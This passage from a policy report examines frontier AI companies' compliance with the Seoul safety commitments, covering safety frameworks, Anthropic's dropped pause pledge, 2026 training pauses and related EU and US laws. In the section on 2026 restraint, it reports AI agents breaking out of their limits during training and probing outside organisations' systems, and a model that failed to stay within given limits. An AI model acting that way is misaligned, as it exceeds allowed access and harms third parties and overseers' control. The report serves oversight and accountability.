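| 29 August | Had named three outside testers to TIME and said that the British institute received the model after its release |

The last entry followed an open letter. Sixty British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It has since gained three more signatories. PauseAI UK is a campaign group whose volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. The letter relied mainly on paragraph VIII, under which companies explain what part outsiders play in assessing their risks. It asked Google to treat any publicly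 accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say who tested each model and when.

Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Its spokesperson added that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The statement was accurate but could easily mislead. It described the checks as part of the development process, but Google gave the model to AISI, the British institute, only after the public had started using it.

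TIME and Nolan both date the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place in May. The error does not affect the accusation, since Google signed well before the release whichever date is used.

Google did not clearly violate Paragraph I. The letter describes a promise to test models before deployment with input from independent evaluators, but this combines a firm commitment with a weaker one. Companies firmly promised to assess the risks before deploying a model, and said only that assessments "should also consider" outside results, as appropriate. Google says it ran its own tests before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. Still, an evaluation that begins after release cannot inform the decision to release, so PauseAI had some grounds for saying Google violated the spirit of the paragraph.

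In the preamble to the Seoul commitments, companies commit to reporting publicly what their models can do, and in paragraph VII they promise transparency about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs. Neither promise has a deadline, and a report published three weeks after a model's release is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on the model in its first week. Google eventually did a good deal of what both promises require. The 2023 White House commitments, which Google had also accepted, were stricter because they called for a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

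Google's reason for the delay was weak. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said that experimental rollouts were a limited way to collect feedback before the full launch. But days earlier Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The Seoul text makes no exception for experiments, and a reasonable definition of deployment would include a free product available to that many people.

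The case against Google is strongest under paragraph VIII, although the wording is ambiguous. It may require a company only to describe its usual practice in general terms, or to explain who tested each model. The second reading makes more sense here because Google's practice had changed. Google had given the institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate, one of them before release if Politico was right, so a general statement that it worked with the institute would have been misleading about Gemini 2.5 Pro. On this reading, Google was in breach from the model's release until at least 28 April, and arguably until August, when it gave an explanation in reply to a TIME journalist, five months late.

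Google was not obviously the worst offender. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group chose to focus on Google partly because Google DeepMind is based in London. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool that February without a safety report and published one 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report by the end of August. OpenAI issued no report at all for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since the company's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. This is the strongest of the companies' defences, because the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models.

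None of this involved abandoning a product. If Google had finished its tests before the release, as it said, it only had to write up the results or delay the launch until they were written up. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed growing pressure on companies to be first. Poor organisation may also have contributed, since a company can release models faster than its staff can write the reports. A fairly small burden made several signatories late, which is not encouraging for promises that would require them to give up a whole model.

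### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made such a promise before it signed anything in Seoul. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Each level required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

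The policy's one serious test while that pledge was in force came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the third level, designed mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it was often unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, and in such cases applied the safeguards as a precaution. It says the policy led it to build better classifiers, filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. This is the company's assessment of its own policy, but it describes roughly what paragraph IV calls for, since a model approached the threshold and the company did expensive work before carrying on.

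In the same month, Anthropic made the third level easier to meet. On 14 May it excluded all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders from the list of attackers that its security had to withstand. Previously it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level came from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but outsiders should distrust this kind of change, because the company narrowed a requirement just as it was about to apply.

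Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to use whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it wants to follow those recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor reported this as the end of the pledge to pause, and cited an Anthropic executive who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

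Anthropic's main stated reason was that the danger to the public depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing one of its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because better models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic also said that American politics had turned against regulation. It added that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for higher levels, such as security strong enough to stop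 the most capable governments from stealing a model.

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely. Instead, it admitted that it could no longer make the promise. That is more honest than what several other companies have done with their thresholds, but it protects the public less than the original pledge would have if Anthropic had kept it.

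What remains of the pledge is in an appendix about competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until its own safety measures are at least as good |
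| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. "Highly capable" is also a narrow term. In version 3.0 it meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that could help experts make a new biological weapon, but could not speed up AI research that much, would not count. For such a model, Anthropic firmly commits to applying protections at least as strong as its third level to more kinds of use, but it does not say it will stop if they prove inadequate.

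Anthropic has since softened the change a little. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April 2026, made clear that the company might pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4, from July, says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix does not require a pause. That commitment is hard to break because it only requires Anthropic to consider pausing. The policy also has new duties that outsiders can check, above all a public report every three to six months on the risks of its models, with outside reviewers in some cases.

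### Does the Seoul text allow this?

Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with the stop clause in paragraph IV, which applies even if a company's competitors are careless. Anthropic remains on the official list of signatories, so in principle it still promises to stop, although it says in its policy that it cannot promise this.

Anthropic's best defence is that the preamble allows companies' approaches to "evolve". It met the conditions for such changes better than most companies did. It announced the change, gave reasons and kept a log of earlier versions, although its announcement does not mention Seoul. Anthropic did nothing wrong if that permission is read broadly, but on the narrower and more natural reading, its new policy falls short of paragraph IV. Even so, it would break the central promise only if it went ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds.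 In February 2026 Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others moved on, "has not yet arisen".

Companies could also defend such clauses by citing paragraph II, which lets them base thresholds on estimates of risk and "other relevant risk factors". A company might define its threshold by how much danger its model adds to what is already available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its limit is adding one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Releasing its new model when nothing similar exists would add three points, so it must hold the model back. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, attackers have most of the help they need, and a second model might add only 0.3 points, which is low enough for the company to release it.

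If neither company has released its model yet and each expects the other to go first, each can count its own contribution as 0.3 percentage points and release. The chance of an attack then rises by 3.3 points, although neither company believes it has crossed its threshold. Under a limit on the total risk from a model, both would have stopped.

Some clauses fit the Seoul text better than others. Meta's rule of stopping only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat is lax, but Meta stated it in advance. Google's warning that its measures "may depend" on what others adopt is harder to defend, because Google does not say which measures would lapse or what would have to happen first. OpenAI could use its clause on rivals' practices and still comply with paragraph IV only if it could show that the remaining risk was below its threshold, not just that its safeguards were at least as good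 as a competitor's.

Anthropic's change conflicts with the stop clause most openly, because the company still describes the capabilities that worry it and the safeguards it thinks they require, but does not promise to stop if those safeguards are missing. Every signatory knew in May 2024 that it had competitors, and the stop clause was worth having only if companies would keep to it anyway. There is still a reasonable case that Anthropic's policy is right for a company in a race. Conditional promises can work when companies can verify one another's conduct, but Anthropic concedes in an appendix that it will often lack the information to know which conditions apply.

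### Restraint in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work a few months after Anthropic gave up its unilateral pledge. The pauses followed incidents in which AI agents broke out of their limits during training or tests and attacked or probed other organisations' computer systems.

OpenAI's decisions in August and early September appear in its *Path to Astra* (2026) and in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The later decisions are reported in the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

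| When in 2026 | Company | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | The incidents, and the need for stronger controls |
| August | Anthropic | Stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks | The incidents |
| September | OpenAI | Released GPT-6 Astra but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers | The model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's framework |
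| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models again | It wanted additional safeguards before resuming |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given |

Neither company appears to have cited the Seoul commitments. OpenAI tied the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra to its own Preparedness Framework, while the pauses were mainly responses to things that had gone wrong. The Seoul commitments include adopting a framework with thresholds, so the restricted release is indirectly connected to them, but OpenAI had adopted its framework several months before the summit.

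GPT-6 Astra is the clearest test of paragraph IV so far because it was the first model OpenAI placed at its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI did well on paragraph II, which requires companies to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and on paragraph VII, because it announced the result publicly. Two days later, it began releasing the model. It planned to extend access to ordinary paying customers through a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

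Whether this complied with paragraph IV depends on how one interprets a threshold. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped, because filters do not remove a capability. OpenAI, like most companies, treats the threshold as a trigger for stronger safeguards, in which case it complied if it honestly judged them sufficient. When it signed in Seoul, OpenAI had a stricter rule that set a maximum risk score. Outsiders can attack the filters, but they cannot easily check whether everyone with access to the full version is trustworthy or whether the model is secure against theft.

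The pauses may have gone beyond what paragraph IV requires. The clause obliges a company to stop only if it cannot bring a risk below a threshold, and neither company is known to have said that it had found such a risk. Anthropic's revised policy did not clearly oblige it to pause either, which gives some support to its claim that it would still hold back when it saw good reason to. But a company that pauses voluntarily could decide not to pause next time without breaking a commitment.

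OpenAI came closest to what the stop clause describes when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was finished or nearly finished, and competitors were still releasing theirs, but OpenAI gave up the planned launch because of a safety test. This is better evidence of restraint than any published framework. However, the news came out through the Wall Street Journal, and the reported reason includes no reference to a threshold. OpenAI may have applied its framework, or it may have decided that customers would not want a model that exceeds its instructions.

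The restraint was also at least partly temporary. By late November 2026 the British institute was testing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had either resumed training or done most of the work on that model before it paused. A delay of weeks or months is a real sacrifice in this industry, and it may be all that good safeguards require. But it is a smaller sacrifice than never releasing a model, and no signatory has publicly said that it permanently abandoned a model because it could not make the model safe enough.

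## Would the companies have acted the same without signing?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have cited the Seoul commitments when it held back work in 2026, so the best place to look for their effect is in companies' safety frameworks. The deadline probably made several companies publish their frameworks sooner. It is less clear that signing led any company to write a framework it would never have written otherwise, and there is almost no evidence that signing changed how companies build or release models.

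Twelve of the 20 signatories (60%) published a framework, which was part of what they had promised. Estimating the effect of signing requires subtracting the companies that would have published one anyway, which could be anywhere from none to all twelve.

### Who already had a framework

Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks well before the Seoul summit, and Google published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened. Ritchie and colleagues write that the commitments were inspired by these three frameworks. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, said the usual view was that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "have safety plans and other companies don't".

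Magic is a special case, because it published its policy in 2024 but did not sign until February 2025.

| Group | Organisations | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 of 3 |
| Signed in Seoul without one | Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai | 7 of 13 |
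| Published one after Seoul, then signed | Magic | 1 of 1 |
| Signed in February 2025 without one | 01.ai, MiniMax, Nvidia | 1 of 3 |

Three of the 20 signatories had frameworks before the summit, and nine of the other 17 published one afterwards. The summit can therefore have led to at most nine frameworks. Magic's framework cannot have resulted from its own signature, which leaves eight frameworks among 16 companies. Nvidia signed only three days before the deadline, so the fairest group to judge is the 13 companies that signed in Seoul without a framework. Seven of them (54%) published one.

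The count would rise to nine of 13 if it included the documents that IBM and Samsung published in response to the commitments. Signing probably did affect these two companies, although neither produced the framework it had promised.

The ceiling of nine counts only companies that may have adopted a framework because they signed. Signing could also have led the other three to revise their older frameworks, but only Google published its revision close to the deadline, the week before the Paris summit. Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024, and OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. Summits had also influenced the original versions of these three frameworks. The British government was asking developers for safety policies before Bletchley, and the timing of Google's first framework suggests that the company wanted something to show in Seoul. Preparations for the summits may have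 influenced these companies more than their signatures did.

### Companies that never signed

It is hard to compare signatories with non-signatories because nearly every leading Western developer signed. The obvious non-signatories to compare are Chinese, and in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at two of them, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. But Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute that never signed, tested models against "red lines" in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It thinks a developer should suspend development or deployment if a model crosses these lines, which closely resembles what the signatories promised.

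One of these three non-signatories, the Shanghai institute, has something like a framework. If a third of the 13 companies would also have published one without signing, that makes about four, and signing would account for the other three of the seven frameworks. If the institute is excluded because it is not a company, the rate among non-signatories falls to zero, and signing would account for all seven. With so few organisations to compare, the estimate depends almost entirely on which ones are included.

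A comparison within China is fairer, and it shows no effect from signing. Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai signed but published no framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign, published none either. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Zhipu an overall safety score of 0.88, on a scale where an A is 4.0. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87, even though the institute counts participation in the Seoul commitments as one of its 37 indicators. DeepSeek scored only 0.47, but Mistral, which signed, scored 0.33.

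Comparing signatories with companies that never signed would understate the effect of the Seoul commitments if those commitments also influenced the non-signatories. Chinese developers have their own domestic commitments, and METR lists an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on how these mirror the Seoul text.

### The rush before Paris

The dates are the best evidence that the promise mattered. Six of the 13 companies published a framework by the deadline, five of them in the first ten days of February 2025. The Paris summit opened 265 days after the Seoul summit did. If the six companies had chosen their dates at random over that period, about 0.2 frameworks would be expected in the last ten days (6 × 10 ÷ 265), compared with the five that were published.

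The copy of Amazon's framework that METR links to has a file name ending in "2-7-final-2-9". Amazon appears to have finished the document on 7 February, then revised it on 9 February, the day before the summit.

This rush is hard to explain without the deadline. No law required a framework that week, and companies that were only copying one another would probably have published over many months. Also, no signatory is known to have published its first framework after March 2025.

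But a deadline can also speed up a document that was coming anyway. A company that had planned to publish its framework in the summer of 2025 might have published a few months earlier to have it ready for the Paris summit. Earlier publication has some value when companies release new models every quarter, but it matters much less than whether a company has a framework at all.

Some companies also publicly accepted the deadline but did not meet it. When Inflection AI signed, its co-founder Reid Hoffman said in the UK government's press release that the company looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France. Inflection has not published a framework. Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit, so Inflection may no longer have had a frontier model for a framework to cover.

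### New laws and imitation

Companies also had legal reasons to write frameworks. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and two drafts of the code of practice for powerful models were circulating by the Paris summit. California's legislature also passed a bill requiring safety protocols in August 2024. The governor vetoed it the next month, but a different law, SB 53, followed in September 2025. METR's December 2025 comparison prints passages from SB 53 and the EU code beside the companies' frameworks, and both the law and the code call for thresholds. In early 2025, a lawyer at Meta or Microsoft could have guessed that the company would eventually need a framework.

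The laws explain the later revisions of the frameworks better than they explain the first versions. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU. No such deadline fell in February 2025. Still, because of the laws, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would probably have frameworks today even if they had never gone to Seoul.

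Cohere, G42 and Naver are smaller developers based outside the United States and the EU, and were probably under less legal pressure. If any companies wrote frameworks only because they had signed, these three are the most likely.

Frameworks written after Seoul tend to be weaker than earlier ones. In the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, the three companies that had frameworks before the summit average 29% and the other nine average 16%. The first three had more time to improve their documents, but some of the others may also have written theirs mainly to meet a deadline.

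The legal pressure was partly connected to the summits, however. Velasco and colleagues say the EU code built on the commitments companies had made there. If they are right, leaving out everything companies did because of the code would also leave out part of Seoul's influence.

Imitation is another possible cause. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, before any summit had asked for one. By March 2025, according to METR, the nine newer frameworks had many of the same components as the first three. Companies copying their competitors would produce this similarity, but so would companies obeying the Seoul text, which drew on the same three documents. The omissions are more informative. All nine companies with newer frameworks said how they would update their policies, and six set capability thresholds, but only five gave conditions for halting deployment and four gave conditions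 for halting development. Most left out at least one of these two conditions, although both were in the documents they could copy and in the text they had signed.

Companies may also have needed help. Wang and colleagues point out that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, publishes guidance on putting frameworks into practice. All six companies that belonged to it at the end of 2024 published frameworks, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. But the members include several of the world's richest companies, which attract more scrutiny and can afford more staff, so the guidance may not be the reason they published.

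### What company staff have said

Testimony from inside the companies could partly answer this question, but there is very little. Velasco and colleagues claim that the summits strengthened companies' safety teams, but they give no names, examples or data. They wrote before the Paris summit, when most of the frameworks did not yet exist. The Google DeepMind staff among them were not well placed to say how signing affected companies without a framework, because their own company already had one.

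It is plausible that signing helped safety staff argue for resources inside the companies. A safety researcher who wants ten more testers has a better argument if the chief executive has promised "sufficient resources" in front of two governments. Convincing testimony would describe a particular decision, such as a larger budget or a delayed launch, and explain why managers would have decided differently without the promise. No employee of a signatory appears to have given such an account in public.

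Companies could do more to document how they act on their commitments. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. The page also shows that the same risk assessment can help fulfil promises made to the White House, to the G7 and in Seoul, which makes it difficult to credit any one text.

### The White House commitments

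The 2023 White House commitments offer a larger set of promises to examine. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators and found public evidence that companies had met, on average, just over half of them. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

Wang and colleagues report their lowest average score, for protecting model weights, as 17% in the abstract but 23% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, a software company. They list it among eleven companies that scored zero, but give it 100% in a table. Counting Palantir as zero gives 17%.

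Even a correct score of zero does not prove that a company broke a commitment, because the companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight. A company that lets only a dozen engineers copy its model weights, without disclosing this publicly, has done much of what it promised on security but will still score zero.

Some of the high scores are also weak evidence that the commitments changed what companies did. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models received full marks. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, and companies would presumably have advertised their products without making commitments to the president.

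The study cannot measure the commitments' effect on the companies, since it has no scores from before the commitments and no companies that stayed out. But the differences between groups suggest that some companies were already closer to what the White House wanted. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. The scores support this explanation, because six of those seven companies were members of the Frontier Model Forum and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%. The kind of company seems to have mattered more than two extra months under the commitments.

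Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, tailored commitments and public verification. Public verification would do the most to show whether signing affects what companies do. The researchers suggest asking each company for a report six months after it signs, which would help clarify whether the company had changed its conduct, as well as whether that conduct matched the text. The Seoul commitments improved on the White House ones by requiring a named document by a fixed date, but nobody asked the signatories what they would have published if they had not signed.

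### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has had the kind of comparison that AI lacks. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association later launched Responsible Care, a programme in which members accepted codes of practice on safety and pollution. In the early years the association required no outside audits and set no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

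Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports required by American law. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Members' plants improved more slowly than non-members' plants.

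Companies that chose to join may have been different from the start, so the programme did not necessarily cause their slower improvement. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that plants in the programme had about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than similar plants outside it.

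Pollution was falling across the industry at the time, so a study of members alone would have found cleaner plants after the programme began and might well have credited the programme. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by crediting the Seoul commitments because frameworks have since grown longer and cover more risks. King and Lenox's explanation also applies to AI. Without sanctions, a company could share in the programme's good reputation while spending little, and a Seoul signatory with a thin framework can do the same.

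But their result does not imply that signing made AI companies less careful. Members of Responsible Care joined it through their trade association, while the Seoul signatories each agreed to a specific text with a deadline. A larger obstacle to judging the effect of signing is the lack of data. King and Lenox had ten years of emissions data for both members and non-members because the law required every large plant to report. No comparable record exists of the risks that AI companies take, and scores for their safety frameworks mostly assess written policies rather than the risks themselves.

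### G7 pledges

Researchers have scored governments' summit promises for decades. In *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (1992), George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels examined 209 economic undertakings by the G7 countries. On their scale, 1 meant a government had fully kept its promise, and a negative score meant things had moved in the opposite direction. The average score was about 0.32.

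The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored a selection of commitments after each summit since the 1990s. A country gets 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. The long-run average is roughly 0.5, which the group converts to 75%. A country that only partly kept every promise would get 50% on this scale, so 75% is less impressive than it sounds.

The Seoul commitments could easily be scored regularly on a fixed scale, as the Toronto researchers do for the G7, and people could then compare one year with the next. The scores would not show much about whether the commitments changed what companies did. The Toronto researchers look for action that matches a promise, so a government gets credit for a law it had planned before the summit. Nor are the G7 scores a good guide to how well AI companies will keep their promises, since G7 leaders answer to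 voters and meet the same six counterparts every year, while AI companies answer mainly to investors and have no fixed occasion to account for their promises to one another.

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) examined whether governments would have acted the same without a G7 summit. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels, and both did so. Putnam argued that neither would have acted without the summit. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy and used the foreign pressure to win an argument it had been losing. Putnam thought the pressure would have failed if nobody inside the government had agreed with it.

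If the Seoul commitments did strengthen safety teams, they probably did so by letting staff who already wanted stricter testing point to the chief executive's signature. They would have helped least at companies with no such staff. Putnam drew on accounts from people who had taken part in the Bonn negotiations, but similar accounts from AI companies may take years to appear because many employees have signed confidentiality agreements.

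## Have the Seoul promises become law?

Most of what companies promised in Seoul now has a counterpart in law somewhere. The EU and California both require developers of the most capable models to have a safety framework, and New York will do so from January 2027. The stop clause has made the least progress. Legislatures in California and New York each passed a similar clause, but California's governor vetoed the bill and New York's governor negotiated the clause out of it. The closest remaining provision is in an EU code that companies may decline to sign.

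### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models, must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has systemic risk. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the detailed rules said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

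The Act sets out these duties in a few lines. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote over nine months. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

In the chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework with measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which their model has not yet reached. They must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy of the framework and a report on each new model. At least once a year, signatories check whether they have followed their framework and record any failure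 to do so.

Measure 4.2 of the Code closely resembles the stop clause. Signatories will "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If not, they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and keep it off the market or withdraw it as necessary. Because the Code includes use, it also covers models that a company runs only internally, which the Seoul text arguably does not. The company still judges first whether the risks are acceptable. It might argue that its model adds little to the danger from models already on sale, but it has to put that argument in writing to a regulator.

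Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the Code, although each has weakened or qualified its own pledge to pause. If one of them went ahead with a model because a competitor had, it would have to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable, and pointing to the competitor may not be enough.

The Code requires companies to publish less about their frameworks than they promised in Seoul. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could therefore comply fully with the Code even if nobody outside the company and the Commission had read its framework.

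Nine of the 20 Seoul signatories have signed the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only this chapter. If IBM or Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it must now give the AI Office the kind of framework it never published after Seoul. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the Chinese, Korean or Emirati companies that signed at Seoul has signed any part of the Code.

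The Commission could not enforce these duties in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The power to order a recall is probably more important than the fines, because it lets someone other than the developer decide that a model is too dangerous to sell. But it covers only the EU market, so the Commission could not stop an American company from training the model or selling it in the United States. The Commission also needs people who can judge the evidence. In 2025 the safety chapter's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at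 the frontier.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The framework must explain how the company defines thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also lists a duty to report certain safety incidents.

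Under SB 53, a company can break the law by violating its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework says that the company "may" pause when a model crosses a threshold, the company does not violate it by continuing.

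A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it.

California nearly enacted a stop clause in SB 1047, a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulation (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The later bill, SB 53, adopted key parts of the group's report but has no equivalent prohibition. An earlier committee analysis describes a draft that required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

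Much the same happened in New York. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, omits this prohibition. It also leaves out independent audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

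The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter than SB 53 in a few places. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million, and developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days unless life is in imminent danger. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The office could matter more than the fines if it uses this power to make vague frameworks more specific.

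Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so someone outside the company would check whether it did what it said it would do. Auditors would still struggle to judge this if the company's framework was full of terms like "may" and "as appropriate".

### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to the most capable systems, starting at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, the same figure as in California. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

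The Act does not require a published framework, thresholds or a promise to stop. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and a developer that neglects the safety duties can be fined only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. For a company the size of Samsung, the embarrassment of an official order would matter far more than the fine. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year, so the first fines cannot come before January 2027.

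### What has a match

The table compares the Seoul company commitments with these laws. California and New York share a column because the texts of their laws are nearly identical, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes. The EU column describes the Code of Practice.

| Seoul company commitments | EU | California and New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble: publish a safety framework | Give it to the AI Office, and publish a summary if necessary | Publish it, with some redactions | No match |
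| I: assess risks | Full assessment before sale, lighter tests throughout | Describe the assessments, carry them out and publish summaries | Assess risks throughout the system's life |
| II: set thresholds | Measurable tiers of risk | Explain how the company defines its thresholds | No match |
| III: explain safeguards | Yes, for each tier | Yes | Reduce risks, without a published plan |
| IV: plan for a model that reaches a threshold | Yes | Yes | No match |
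| IV: stop clause | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | **No match** | **No match** |
| V: keep improving | Keep the framework state of the art | Review the framework every year | No match |
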